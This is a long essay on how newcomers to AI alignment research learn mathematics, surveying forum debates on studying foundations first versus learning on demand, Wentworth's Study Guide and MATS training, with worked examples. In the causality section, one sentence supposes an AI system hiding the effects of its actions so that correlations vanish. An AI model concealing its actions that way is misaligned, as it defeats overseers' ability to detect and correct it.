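Soares, Turner and Udell all wrote about *Linear Algebra Done Right*, and other LessWrong readers praised it for showing how the subject works. NaiveTortoise wrote in *NaiveTortoise's Short Form Feed* that they had read most of it, done many of the exercises and liked the practice in proofs, but wanted more examples and more on how to compute eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor by which the matrix scales some nonzero vector while keeping it on the same line. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3)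 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A reader can learn to prove general theorems about eigenvalues without learning how to compute these two.

NaiveTortoise felt they were learning better from Georgi Shilov's *Linear Algebra*, which is more concrete and introduces the messy but useful determinant early. They preferred to see what a subject was for before going into depth, and had struggled to learn principles without a base of practice. A reader with an electrical engineering degree, by contrast, thought they were a worse engineer because their courses had taught them to apply equations without much theory. Both may be right about themselves, so someone who gives up on Axler should probably try another book before deciding they can't learn linear algebra.

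### The people who didn't write

Soares and Turner show that a person with a technical education and no research record in mathematics can study alone and go on to publish. Their accounts also give some idea of how much work this takes. One forum commenter who knew both estimated a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years. That effort includes much more than studying textbooks, such as developing a habit of looking for concrete examples and a willingness to admit when a plan has failed. The same commenter could think of nobody else who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive by deliberate training.

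The outcome also depended on who was hiring. In October 2019 a forum user asked whether someone like Soares could still become a MIRI mathematician, having found no new hires of that kind since mid-2017. One reader replied that they had a similar background and had discovered Soares's story in 2018, but had concluded that MIRI was full and decided to take a mathematics degree instead. Even if they had studied all the books Soares did, they might have found no workshop to attend.

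People who fail at this route also have less to fall back on. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* points out that someone who fails to enter safety research based on machine learning can use some of what they learned in a well-paid industry job, while knowledge of agent foundations is unlikely to be useful elsewhere. Few people who fail this way publish an account of it, but one person who left alignment described the end of their attempt. Job applications had taken up to a week each and distracted them from research. They considered practicing machine learning for three months before applying for engineering jobs, but decided during the Covid pandemic that they couldn't risk losing income and took a software job as soon as they could.

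None of these accounts can show how often the route works, or whether Soares would have reached the workshop sooner by starting with MIRI's open problems. He and Turner were also doing research for part of the time they were reading, which makes it even harder to attribute their progress to the books alone. Journals that people start before they know the outcome, as the student did in 2025, would at least record some of the failures if someone followed up on the journals that stop.

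## The case for learning mathematics on demand, and the replies

Some people who started on the same reading lists gave them up and argued that others should too. Two exchanges, one in 2019 and one a few years later, cover most of the arguments, though none of the participants had figures on how learners fared.

### A learner who gave up on foundations

In 2019 an aspiring AI safety researcher described trying to study computability theory, set theory and type theory in depth, hoping they would one day help with AI safety. The researcher had come to think this was a mistake and recommended lazy, or just-in-time, learning instead. They rejected both extremes, saying that people who can't do arithmetic should learn some before going into AI safety, but that nobody needs to become a world-famous mathematician before reading a first paper.

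The lazy learner first argued that it usually takes several years to become proficient in the foundations of mathematics, and that a person could spend those years reading research on AI safety. They expected people to answer that any subject might turn out to be useful, but that doesn't help anyone choose between subjects. They thought a learner should ask what would be most useful to study next, and choose type theory only if an hour of it was worth more than an hour of machine-learning papers.

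This is a good way to put the question, though "several years" is too long for some purposes. After eighteen weeks of reading, Soares could help find a new result at a MIRI workshop. He had learned roughly what one team's papers required but wasn't proficient in the foundations of mathematics, which is a much larger task.

The lazy learner also argued that people who learn as they go will learn what is relevant, because they study whatever they keep running into. But what they run into depends on what they read. Someone who read only machine-learning papers would meet probability distributions every week and probably never meet provability logic, even if provability logic were the key to alignment. The lazy learner thought it a safe bet that foundational mathematics wouldn't matter for understanding normal machine-learning research any time soon, since the mathematics useful there had changed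 little over many years. That may be right, but it doesn't help someone considering agent foundations.

Motivation also mattered to them. Learning on demand felt like learning something important, while working through foundations felt like homework. They admitted that people who study the foundations of mathematics as a hobby should take the advice less seriously. In another post that year, they said that reading textbooks didn't suit them, partly because the books seemed too formal. One reader who used to feel the same way had learned to like textbooks by choosing ones with clear explanations and good examples, and by opening them only to look up something specific. The reader then found what to learn next in the neighbouring chapters.

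The lazy learner listed several reasons to learn foundations first. People without solid foundations may not know what they are missing, and may think vaguely about AI where they could be rigorous. If advanced AI is decades away, foundations may stay useful however the field changes, while the mathematics in current papers may not.

They also weren't sure that MIRI's approach was correct, and they didn't think foundational mathematics was what they could do best. These are reasons to choose a different kind of research and have little to do with when to study. A newcomer who does want to work on agent foundations can still learn the mathematics on demand, by opening one of MIRI's papers and looking up the logic she can't follow.

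### Proofs first, and the hard part later

One commenter agreed that most topics could wait, including category theory, differential equations, multivariable calculus and anything beyond basic linear algebra. But they would worry about a newcomer without deep experience of writing proofs, the kind people get from graduate-level algebra, topology or combinatorics. The commenter thought people with that experience would notice what else they needed and be able to learn it.

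This reply concedes the lazy learner's point about topics, but it gives up much of the time saved, because students usually reach graduate-level mathematics after several years at university. Turner's experience suggests that less study may be enough, since he credited his fluency with proofs to his first few textbooks. The commenter also admitted a possible bias, having never gone back to learn category theory.

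The lazy learner said elsewhere in the exchange that mathematics isn't inherently difficult and only takes a lot of memorising and practice. But memorising doesn't get a person very far with proofs. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together any finite list of them and adding 1, which gives a number that no prime on the list divides. Suppose a learner has memorised this proof and must show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. She can multiply together any finite list of such primes, multiply the product by 4, and subtract 1. The result leaves a remainder of 3. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 have a product that also leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor of the required kind that isn't on the list. The change to Euclid's proof is small, but she has to find it herself. If she can't, looking up theorems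 when she needs them won't help much, because she will often need a version that isn't in the book.

A second commenter warned about motivated reasoning. Someone who finds mathematics harder than others do might take this as a sign to contribute in another way, or she might persuade herself that she can follow the same path and do the hard part later, and then never do it. The lazy learner agreed that they should separate what was better for them from what was better for people in general, but thought the argument would hold, though weakly, even for someone who was outstanding at learning every subject.

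The same suspicion applies to people who study first, since studying mathematics can be a way to avoid research. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, describes procrastination caused by "fake prerequisites". Tan had left an email about postdoc plans unanswered because replying seemed to require working out a whole future first. Turner similarly excused himself from tackling the whole alignment problem on the grounds that he should read more papers first. A lazy learner can at least check whether she is avoiding mathematics. If six months on a problem haven't made her learn any, she is probably avoiding it.

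The second commenter also saw the choice as one between subjects, and asked what newcomers would study in depth if not the mathematics behind machine learning and decision theory. The commenter thought significant research impact was very unlikely without near-expertise in at least one relevant topic. The lazy learner replied that someone with moderate experience might still find easy conceptual gains in a new or badly framed problem. The commenter then withdrew the claim that expertise was the only route to impactful research, and called it the most likely one.

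Agent foundations has more badly framed problems than most fields, so if the lazy learner's answer applies anywhere, it should apply there. But noticing that a problem is badly framed may take expertise, and neither of them gave an example of a newcomer who had done it.

Finally, the commenter argued that newcomers who want respect or pay from current researchers probably have to do things those researchers' way until they are established themselves. A respondent in the later exchange went further and advised people who want a job at a large AI company to learn whatever theory the hiring manager values. This may be good career advice even if the theory is useless for alignment, so hiring is a poor test of what a researcher needs to know.

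### Reading papers as soon as there is a question

MIRI's field guide advises readers to let questions guide their reading. In response, a forum user asked when it would be good advice not to look at existing research, and one researcher replied that it almost never is, in alignment or anywhere else.

This researcher didn't want newcomers to work through a list of prerequisites before starting research. They often heard people say they would be ready for AI safety once they had learned linear algebra, probability, computational complexity, machine learning and reinforcement learning. They thought this idea came from published syllabuses and a general sense that one has to be an expert before doing research. Another reader compared this approach to waiting for a licence to think. When the lazy learner mentioned their own post, the researcher agreed with it and said the two of them were recommending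 basically the same thing.

The researcher disagreed with the field guide about when to start reading. They took the guide to mean that people should look at existing research when they feel it would be useful. The researcher thought newcomers should have questions almost immediately, and that one of the first things to do with a question is find out what others have written about it.

The newcomer who used arithmetic to work out what an agent's reward for shutting down has to be would, on the researcher's advice, look for papers as soon as she wondered how to stop the agent caring about the button. She might find the same condition in an afternoon, together with objections that would have taken her weeks to think of. She would look up whatever she couldn't follow instead of taking a course in decision theory first. She could spend the month rediscovering what the papers contain if she ignored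 them, and might not reach the button at all in that time if she began with the course.

The researcher acknowledged that people who read the answer miss what they would have learned by working it out themselves. Trying many approaches that fail teaches people why things are the way they are. The researcher thought this was almost never worth the time, except for someone who wants to understand a subject as deeply as possible and doesn't care how long that takes. Readers may also accept a bad technique because they don't notice its flaws. The researcher's remedy was to get better at finding and questioning the assumptions in an argument.

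Akash (2022), in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, puts more weight on that drawback. The first trap is thinking that one has to be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. Akash says that many people find some kinds of ideas easier to come up with before they have read everything, because afterwards it is hard to ignore other people's framings of a problem. Akash suggests writing down naive hypotheses. A newcomer could satisfy both views by working on her own answer for an hour before she searches for anyone else's.

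That hour is probably worth more in agent foundations than in machine learning, because there is less to read. No published approach has solved the problems of agent foundations, so the one she reads about may itself be a dead end.

### What textbooks don't teach

In the later exchange, a forum user asked what mix of advance study and filling in gaps gives the quickest and deepest insights in alignment. One respondent, who had spent about a year building their skills, favoured getting to problems early. They would first learn only the mathematics that seemed obviously necessary (for them, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and pick up the rest as needed. They wanted newcomers to reach the point of posing and solving small problems so that they would get some feedback, and thought Wentworth's study guide asked for too much background before people started working on the problem.

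The respondent's main reason was that conceptual alignment research has difficult steps even for people who know the mathematics. A researcher who wants to give an agent some desirable property has to decide what she wants before she can define it formally, and the respondent considered both steps philosophy. One of their examples was conservatism, which roughly means avoiding risky or unfamiliar actions.

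Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining 10 points and a 1% chance of losing 500, while doing nothing scores 0. The action gains 4.9 points on average. A researcher might define a conservative agent as one that judges each action by its worst outcome, ignoring outcomes with a probability below 1%. That agent does nothing. If she raises the cut-off to 2%, it takes the action. She might instead let the agent do only what a trusted person has done in the same situation, and then its choice depends on what that person did. She can learn to do these calculations from a probability textbook, but not which definition captures what she meant by conservatism, or whether she should drop the idea.

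The respondent conceded that researchers in a preparadigmatic field might need to learn every subject that could be useful. But the respondent thought it perverse to do this before looking at the subproblems others have isolated and making some progress on them, because that work could greatly narrow what researchers need to study.

This is a strong argument against expecting textbooks to be enough, and Turner's regrets about his choice of topic are consistent with it. It is a weaker argument for putting textbooks off. The researcher who has settled on a definition of conservatism still needs probability to prove anything about it, and she may think of better definitions if she has already seen several. The respondent agreed that textbooks might give people ideas.

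The respondent was also pessimistic about most independent conceptual research, and advised newcomers to learn how to do research first, for example by doing half a PhD or working with someone experienced. Half a PhD takes two or three years, far longer than Soares spent on his textbooks. For a newcomer with a year of savings, this route would be no quicker than a reading list, though she would spend the time doing research under supervision.

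### Mathematics learned inside one problem

Another respondent, who admitted a strong bias towards study, agreed that starting with a problem saves time, gives people experience of research, and means they can always ask what a new piece of mathematics means in their own case. But the respondent thought this last advantage was mixed, because people who meet a concept only inside one problem may base their understanding on atypical examples. They then find it harder to see how the concept fits with the rest of its subject, and are less likely to think of it when they need it again.

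For example, a newcomer who has met equilibria only through debate could easily think that if one player uses a strategy from one equilibrium and the other uses a strategy from another, the result is always an equilibrium. This is true in zero-sum games such as debate, where every equilibrium also gives a player the same payoff. But suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. The newcomer's mistake would matter if she moved on to cooperation between AI agents, where much of the difficulty is getting them to the same equilibrium, and to a good one.

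*Learning from LLMs* makes a similar complaint about a chatbot that tried to connect every question to its user's interests. It offered a GARCH model, which describes how the volatility of something like a share price changes over time, as a first example of regression. The user wanted to start with ordinary least squares, which fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of squared errors. The connections were sometimes real, but the user didn't need them to learn the basics. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a learner's interests can lead to a bad first example.

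The study-first respondent saw the opposite risk in textbooks, which may teach only the most typical examples. To counter this, they suggested playing with the material and keeping in mind one's "Hamming problem" (the most important problem in one's field, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming). They also thought that people who study a subject in order feel less pressure to get past each step, and that they learn what progress in a field feels like.

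In the end they recommended that newcomers learn linear algebra and probability as subjects in their own right. For much of the rest of alignment, they thought it would be enough to know what each theory is about and look it up when necessary. The problem-first respondent also wanted newcomers to learn those two subjects early and most other things later, so the two respondents disagreed less than one would expect from the question.

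Turner best remembered the real analysis he was using in his research, which suggests that using mathematics in a problem helps people remember it. This doesn't show that they can use it in a different problem, which was the respondent's concern. One reader of Turner's account recommended two separate kinds of reading. Learners would go through papers, write down everything they didn't know and look it up in a textbook. They would also read most of a textbook, including the later chapters, to get an overview of the field without trying to master every detail.

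### Two years or five

In a January 2024 forum post, one writer thought five years was almost a reasonable time to learn one or two subfields of mathematics deeply enough to make original contributions, but that dangerous AI might be only a year or two away. The writer also considered the possibility that nobody can work backwards from the alignment problem to the mathematics it needs ("backchaining"). If both were true, researchers would have to learn a lot of mathematics within a year or two. The writer called these views strong hunches, weakly held, and proposed looking for faster ways to learn.

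People more often use short timelines as a reason to start research immediately. Whether they are one depends on how much a newcomer can do without studying. Suppose she has T years in which her research can make a difference, and a year of study would make her k times as productive afterwards. If she studies first she produces k(T − 1) units of research, and if she starts at once she produces T. When k is 2, studying first is better only if she has more than two years. When k is 1.5, she needs more than three. But if she can get nowhere without the mathematics, starting at once produces nothing, and a year of study is worthwhile even if she has only 18 months. (The calculation leaves out whatever she would learn while doing research, which favours starting early.)

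Akash's seventh trap is spending too much time on fundamental mathematics and computer science, for instance by trying to complete MIRI's course recommendations or Wentworth's guide. Akash claims that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in about six months to a year, and advises them to learn linear algebra, the differentiation part of multivariable calculus, probability and basic machine learning very well, and other things as they come up. One commenter, Alex HT, asked how people were supposed to reach the frontier that quickly. Another, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that many alignment experts seem to assume that newcomers are in their early twenties and have no expertise. A statistician who moves into alignment at 45 already has the near-expertise that the critic of the lazy learner asked for, and has less reason to begin with a year of textbooks.

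Another commenter objected that many researchers who have made important contributions have PhDs. They added that since nobody seemed close to solving alignment, it wasn't clear how useful it was to be able to engage with existing research. Someone replied that if AGI was perhaps two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up much of the time left. A two-year course begun when the post appeared would have ended in late 2024, and UK AISI was still funding new alignment projects in 2026. This doesn't refute the forecast, which was only a possibility, but people who skip preparation because of a short forecast also lose something if the forecast is wrong.

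Unlike a newcomer, who has to choose one plan, a funder can support several. The 2024 post argued that a funder with $100 million who was 80% confident in five-year timelines should still fund slower programmes, including ones that teach mathematics. By the same reasoning, it would make sense for some newcomers to study for a long time while others start now.

Akash continued to recommend the post in *Leveling Up*, a collection published under the forum username Orpheus16 (2023), which lists it first among resources for people with up to about two years' experience in alignment research. The post warns that readers can go too far the other way and never learn the relevant mathematics.

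### Machine learning and agent foundations

Learning on demand should work best close to machine learning, where there are standard textbooks and most papers use the same few branches of mathematics. *Bottom-Up Versus Top-Down Arguments in Machine Learning Education* predicts that it will often fail even there, because people who start from advanced material and work down will repeatedly get stuck on prerequisites they don't realise they are missing, and most will give up. The rest will take longer than they would have with a well-sequenced calculus course, and will probably have more gaps.

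This could easily happen to a newcomer who reads in a paper that a model adjusts its weights by following a gradient, looks up "gradient", and learns to differentiate with respect to one weight at a time. This is enough for a very simple model. The output of a two-layer model has the form f(g(w)), and its derivative is f′(g(w)) × g′(w), by the chain rule. If the paper uses that rule without naming it, she has no term to look up. The prediction comes from someone whose employer sells such courses, but Akash also wants newcomers to learn differentiation very well, so the prediction mostly counts against people who start with no calculus at all.

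In agent foundations, a learner may be unable to work backwards from a goal. One forum writer illustrates real backchaining with a person who wants to eat ice cream. They need to have some at home, so they need to drive to the shop. They have no car, so they plan to order a delivery, which requires money, so they need a job. The person knows how each step would lead to the next and can see where the plan fails. The writer calls backchaining fake when someone chooses an activity first, thinks of a way it could lead to the goal, and then presents this as if they had started from the goal. A newcomer who says she is studying type theory because alignment requires it is probably doing this, since nobody can yet fill in the steps between type theory and alignment. She might do better to admit that she is curious about type theory.

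The lazy learner's argument about relevance also works for problems that agent foundations researchers have already isolated, provided that she reads papers on agent foundations and not only on machine learning. A person working on the shutdown problem will soon find that she needs probability, as will a reader of MIRI's papers on self-reference with logic. Someone who can already follow a proof can learn both subjects on demand.

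The lazy learner seems to have grown more doubtful of the older approach to alignment. After GPT-4 appeared, they argued that language models that follow users' instructions are evidence that safe general AI might be easier to build than much of the earlier writing suggested. Others replied that the earlier writers had expected weak systems to follow instructions and had worried about more powerful ones. If the lazy learner is right, fewer people need to work on agent foundations, but those who do will still have to decide when to learn logic.

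The case for learning on demand is weakest for people who want to find new problems in agent foundations or formalize an old one for the first time. They can't look up a tool they don't know exists, and a year spent on one isolated subproblem may show them only the tools already used on it. They have the most to gain from knowing a little about many subjects, which doesn't require finishing a textbook on each.

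## Wentworth's Study Guide: broad study without mastering prerequisites

Wentworth's *Study Guide*, posted in November 2021, is probably the longest reading list a newcomer to alignment theory will come across. It has 42 headings, from data structures to statistical mechanics, though he considers 17 of them useful in general but less so for alignment. He wants people to learn a great deal, in almost any order, and to choose much of what they study next based on the problems that interest them. He says he studied most of these subjects because they bore on a problem he was interested in, and he tells readers to skip many of the usual prerequisites. People still pass the guide on as they would any other reading list. Morrison, for example, mentions it to newcomers straight after MIRI's textbook recommendations.

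### Why the tools have to come from elsewhere

The guide is for students who hope to work on technical problems that nobody understands, a category Wentworth had explained that April in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (johnswentworth, 2021). Engineers basically understand how to build a bridge, so enough money and specialists will reliably produce one, but the same isn't yet true of a cancer cure or a fusion power plant. Wentworth argues that if a field's own tools were enough for such a problem, people would already understand it, so the missing ideas probably have to come from other fields.

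This doesn't quite follow, because a field may have the right tools but lack the data. One commenter pointed out that experiments on most of Wentworth's example problems are very expensive or sometimes unethical. Experimenting with a fusion plasma at a useful scale costs billions of dollars. But expensive experiments aren't the main obstacle in agent foundations, so the argument fits that field better than fusion.

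Wentworth therefore recommends breadth over depth. He thinks a student needs to know a tool only well enough to recognise a problem it might fit and try it out roughly. If she couldn't say even in principle how to model some system, and another field has good tools for modelling it, he thinks she should study that field. He remembers differential equations as the course that took him from being able to model a few isolated things mathematically to being able to model all but a few.

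The rule explains why *Study Guide* includes biology and economics, which Wentworth uses for examples of agents. When an undergraduate asked him how to get a feel for the mathematics of agency, he recommended MIRI's "Embedded Agency" and suggested asking how to calculate what an E. coli bacterium believes and prefers from a full description of the cell's chemistry. A student who tried this would need some reaction kinetics and probably some information theory, and would soon find she also needed a definition of preference.

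### Noticing that a tool applies

*Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand* illustrates recognition with a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player has to find a group of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. If the cards are red-blue, blue-green, red-green and plain red, the first three work, since each colour appears twice. With 31 cards and 30 colours, there are over two billion groups to check. But the player can write each card as a column of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each colour on the card, and look for columns that add up to zero in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Row reduction, a routine method from linear algebra, needs only tens of thousands of steps here and always finds an answer when there are more cards than colours.

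Anyone who has taken linear algebra can do row reduction or look it up. Wentworth thinks the hard part is noticing that the card game Proset is a linear algebra problem. To practise this, he recommends keeping a list of 10 to 20 problems one doesn't know how to solve, and trying each new technique on at least one. His own list once included fusion power, ageing, time travel, beating the financial markets, factoring large integers and genetically engineering a dragon. He chose most of his college classes because they seemed likely to help with at least one of these. When he first studied linear algebra, he used it to look for investments with uncorrelated returns, then spent quite some time trying to apply it to factoring. He credits attempts like these with preparing him to recognise the linear algebra in Proset.

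Factoring was a better choice than it may look. To factor 1,649, divide it into the squares of 41 and 43, which leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80², because its prime factors all appear an even number of times (2 eight times and 5 twice). A short calculation then gives 17 × 97. Some of the fastest known factoring methods use row reduction to search for such products, with primes in place of colours and remainders in place of cards. A student who had learned one of these methods would have a good chance of recognising the same problem in Proset.

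The just-in-time learner starts with a problem and has to find the name of a tool, while Wentworth's student has just learned a tool and asks which of her problems it fits. She therefore doesn't need a clue like the word "circuit" in the formula about debate. In the comments under *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, a reader asked how far to go into one subject before moving on to the next. Wentworth replied that it depends on what the knowledge is for, and that putting off learning things until they are needed is useful if there won't be too much time pressure later. But people can't tell that a technique is relevant until they have studied it, so he concluded that they should learn to recognise when it applies and can safely leave the rest until it comes up.

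Proset is weaker evidence for brief exposure than it first appears. According to *Study Guide*, Wentworth read three textbooks and took two courses on linear algebra, then took two more courses on linear systems. He doesn't say how much of this he did before he encountered the game, but linear algebra may be the subject he has studied most often. He might not have thought of a subject he had encountered only once. Turner forgot almost everything he had read except the analysis he was using, though Wentworth would probably answer that Turner needed problems where he could apply the rest.

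Nobody in these discussions had tested the method on other people. Wentworth suggested practising recognition with flashcards, such as one with a problem described in everyday language, for which the learner names keywords to search. He admitted that he had never used such exercises heavily outside his courses, and had invented them to imitate what he did naturally. Raemon, who selected the post for wider attention on the forum, thought the exercises were plausibly quite useful but hadn't really tried them either. A later reviewer, Alex_Altair, thought the post's main benefit was persuading readers that people can get good at solving hard problems.

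Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, thought it very important to work on problems one can solve with the tools at hand. They were preparing for graduate school in bioengineering without access to a laboratory, so they couldn't try to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they could study how scientists were trying to. The objection matters for beginners because an attempt at time travel will fail however well the student chooses her tools. She might do better to add a few solved problems whose solutions she hasn't seen, so she can check whether she picked the right technique.

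### Which prerequisites to skip

Wentworth mostly advises against introductory courses in real analysis, abstract algebra (the study of systems defined by the rules their operations obey) and topology (the study of properties that survive stretching and bending). He thinks that in practice, insights from algebra and topology are usually irrelevant to a problem or easy to notice in another way. For example, an abstract algebra course might teach row reduction for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, but someone who understands ordinary row reduction can work that out. He calls the first analysis course mostly useless apart from its training in proofs. He wants students to learn to write proofs because alignment theory involves proving things, but he would prefer they learn this in another course.

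One commenter on *Study Guide* objected that these three subjects are the foundations of modern mathematics, and that students usually want to learn advanced ideas in the right order. The commenter also wanted to add measure theory, the rigorous basis of probability. Wentworth replied that he had picked up the relevant parts of measure theory in mathematical finance, and that intermediate courses usually review whatever is useful from the introductory ones. The commenter then pointed out that it was odd to call analysis, algebra and topology introductory, since they are among the hardest undergraduate courses at most universities. Wentworth conceded this. He had gone to Harvey Mudd, a science and engineering college where mathematics students typically took analysis and algebra around the end of their second year. He advised students at ordinary universities to go straight to graduate-level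 courses, though he added that this was obviously not for everyone.

That is a big step for someone who has never written a proof. The commenter had also noticed that Wentworth keeps several prerequisites, including calculus, linear algebra and probability. The subjects he recommends skipping are mostly pure mathematics that he hasn't needed. A student who wants to prove the kind of theorems Turner proved should probably not skip real analysis. Wentworth thought the core concepts of logic mattered but that proving everything carefully was extremely tedious. Researchers working on self-reference, however, often have to change the details of the proofs.

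A broad plan is also limited by what its author leaves out. When someone asked about computational learning theory, Wentworth replied that as far as he knew it had never produced a practically useful result, though he said he might simply be ignorant of one. UK AISI has since published open alignment problems in learning theory. Broad study is meant to help students recognise which questions a subject can answer, and a student who skipped learning theory on Wentworth's advice might not recognise the ones it answers.

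Another reader, who said they weren't an alignment researcher, defended abstract algebra. They had learned a handful of ideas from it, such as that a symmetry is whatever stays unchanged under certain operations. They also valued topology for its exact definitions of intuitive ideas. For instance, a point lies on the boundary of a region if every disc around it, however small, contains points both inside and outside the region. Agent foundations researchers are trying to define much vaguer ideas this exactly, so a few good examples may help them. But the reader didn't much care about the harder theorems in either subject and wished someone would collect the useful concepts from many fields in one book, which is close to what Wentworth wants from a first exposure.

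The guide itself leaves out an assumption in a quick summary. Wentworth writes that people can deduce causes from correlations if they have more than two variables, but a commenter pointed out that this needs a further assumption. Let H and N be independent random quantities with the same variance, and let B = H + N and C = B − 2H. If someone raises B by one without changing H, C also rises by one. But C equals N − H, so B and C have zero correlation, and an investigator who couldn't observe H would see no sign of the connection. The usual defence is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely, but the commenter noted that this ignores processes that push the correlation towards zero. An AI system hiding the effects of its actions might be such a process. Wentworth does tell readers that they need to study causality in more depth than the introduction he links to, and this example is a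 good reason to do so.

### Problems that nobody has formulated

Proset has clear rules and a clear goal. In the comments under *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, adamShimi contrasted it with the question of what a computation is, which the founders of computer science faced. Noticing that a known technique applies seemed less useful there. Wentworth agreed that formulating problems was an important skill, and thought that working on a varied list of hard problems would naturally build it. He had first come to the questions about agents that he now worked on by looking for obstacles that several problems shared.

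adamShimi replied that it is one thing to simplify a well-posed problem and another to get a well-posed problem out of a mess of intuitions. Wentworth didn't think the two skills were so different. His example was P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Researchers have proposed many variants of it, but as far as anyone can tell these keep whatever makes the original hard. Even though the question has an exact statement, he thought that finding a part of it that was really simpler would take the same fuzzy conceptual work.

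He also described how he builds the intuitions that he later turns into mathematics. He tries examples, attempts proofs to see where they fail, varies the problem and looks for similar systems in the real world. When he writes the mathematics, he tries not to add anything he didn't already believe. If he believes only that a quantity increases between 0 and 1, he shouldn't write f(x) = x², because that assumes a particular curve. A broad education helps with some of this, since a student who knows more systems can make more comparisons, but most of the skill comes from practice in research.

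### How long it takes, and for whom

A reader who was quitting a job to study full time asked how long it would take to cover everything in *Study Guide*. Wentworth said that most of it had taken him five or six years, starting from high-school level, and he doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without much better study materials. The reader guessed that people might go twice as fast outside college, which Wentworth found plausible for some people but not most. Even at that speed, it would take two and a half to three years. If the newcomer with a year of savings covered only the 25 headings most relevant to alignment, she would have about two weeks for each and no time left for research.

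Wentworth tells readers that they don't need to study every subject on the list. He calls it "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds something and finishing the list brings no sudden gain. This makes it easier to start, but a student can always add another subject, so she has no clear point at which to begin research. Her list of hard problems helps somewhat, because she has been making small attempts at research all along.

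Wentworth also says the advice is only for people who aren't already struggling with a normal course load. He used to work through a book or a set of lectures before a class began, so that the class would be his second exposure to the material, and he sat in on half a dozen courses at universities where he wasn't enrolled. Someone who finds one mathematics course a term difficult would probably learn less by adding three more, and the advice offers them no alternative.

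One commenter thought the list was too long for anyone to cover in a reasonable time. They liked the advice to put off prerequisites and sit in on courses, but thought students should seek out established mentors, whose personal guidance would more or less replace any general list. One example of such mentorship is the former MIRI manager who began working with Wentworth in 2026, by which time Wentworth had also mentored MATS participants. But few newcomers can get that much of a researcher's time, and a list is most useful to those who can't.

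Another commenter wanted to amend the rule of breadth over depth by advising students to take one small topic, or at most two or three, to an extreme. They had done this with formal language theory, which classifies sets of strings by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. A program that opens a file is such a machine, and the theory let the commenter make a good guess at how easily an attacker could exploit the program with a carefully made file. They didn't think people get insights like this from the basics alone, and worried that students who always stop at the basics may learn not to look at details. Wentworth's own studies fit this amendment quite well, since he kept returning to linear algebra and read E. T. Jaynes's long probability textbook from cover to cover.

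Wentworth linked to the guide again in December 2024, in his post *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*. Four years after the guide appeared, one reader returned to the comments and realised that it described what they had studied. They enjoyed having the toolkit, found it very useful for modelling the world, and would add only category theory. They said it remained to be seen whether any of this would help improve the world.

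## What MATS and other fellowships did about missing mathematics

Wentworth needed five or six years to learn most of what his *Study Guide* recommends. As a mentor at MATS, a research fellowship, he had three months in the summer of 2022 to train about a dozen people. In a programme that short, some participants are bound to lack mathematics their projects need. Organisers can turn these people away, teach them the mathematics, or let them learn it as they go. MATS has mostly relied on selection and on learning through the project, while a few other programmes have tried to teach the mathematics first. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who ran these programmes or took part in them.

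### Three weeks of training

In *MATS Models* (2022), Wentworth describes putting the participants in his stream, the group working under him, into teams of three. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the other two state their ideas clearly and wrote up the results. He thought it was hard to find people with even two of these skills. The theorist was responsible for the mathematics, though Wentworth encouraged everyone to do some of each job. An experimentalist stuck on a proof therefore had someone to ask. Soares, who studied alone, had lost whole days to small mistakes that another person could have corrected in seconds. But a team like this needs a good theorist, and Wentworth found theory skills the hardest to recognise in applicants, partly because aspiring theorists are usually bad at explaining things.

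Wentworth's training took three of the programme's roughly twelve weeks. He used it to teach research habits and didn't try to cover any branch of mathematics. In one exercise, participants read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and made up a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complained that the example was too vague. In another, they turned a story into a mathematical claim. Wentworth's story was about getting ten people to a party. The host has to send everyone the same time and place, which suggests a general claim that a system's actions must be consistent with each other to bring about an unlikely outcome. The partner could ask questions but not suggest answers, because a suggestion can easily replace an idea that is still vague.

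The "framing" exercise comes closest to teaching mathematics. Participants take a concept such as stable equilibrium and look for three examples unlike any they have thought of before. Wentworth hopes this will train people to notice when a concept applies. He guesses that framing exercises for all the relevant concepts could give people 80% of the value of a huge amount of technical knowledge. But someone would first have to study all the technical subjects the long way, pick out the concepts and write the exercises.

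Even if he is right, a beginner would need someone to check her answers. She might give a pencil balanced on its point as an example of a stable equilibrium, when it is an unstable one because a slight push makes the pencil fall. A partner who knows no more than she does might ask for a more concrete example and never notice the mistake. People told Wentworth that they had got a lot out of doing the exercises once, but he said he had no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the skills would last.

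He wrote that he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. The programme lacked time for technical content and for practice on very hard problems. He referred readers to his *Study Guide* for the technical content. His own practice had included at least a month on each of five problems, which in total is longer than the whole fellowship.

### The linear algebra in Experiment Week

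Later in 2022 Wentworth ran a six-week online training programme for another group. A participant called Rohan recorded it day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met four days a week, usually for about an hour, so the workshops took around 24 hours in total, plus homework. By comparison, Soares had spent nearly 500 hours on his textbooks.

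In the first week the participants argued about alignment, proposed solutions and tried to break them, and planned programs for an imaginary computer with unlimited speed. They also had to predict where a metal ball would land after rolling off a toy ramp. The second week, Experiment Week, showed most clearly what happens when people meet a problem without the mathematics for it. The later weeks covered writing, theory, strategy and plans for future work.

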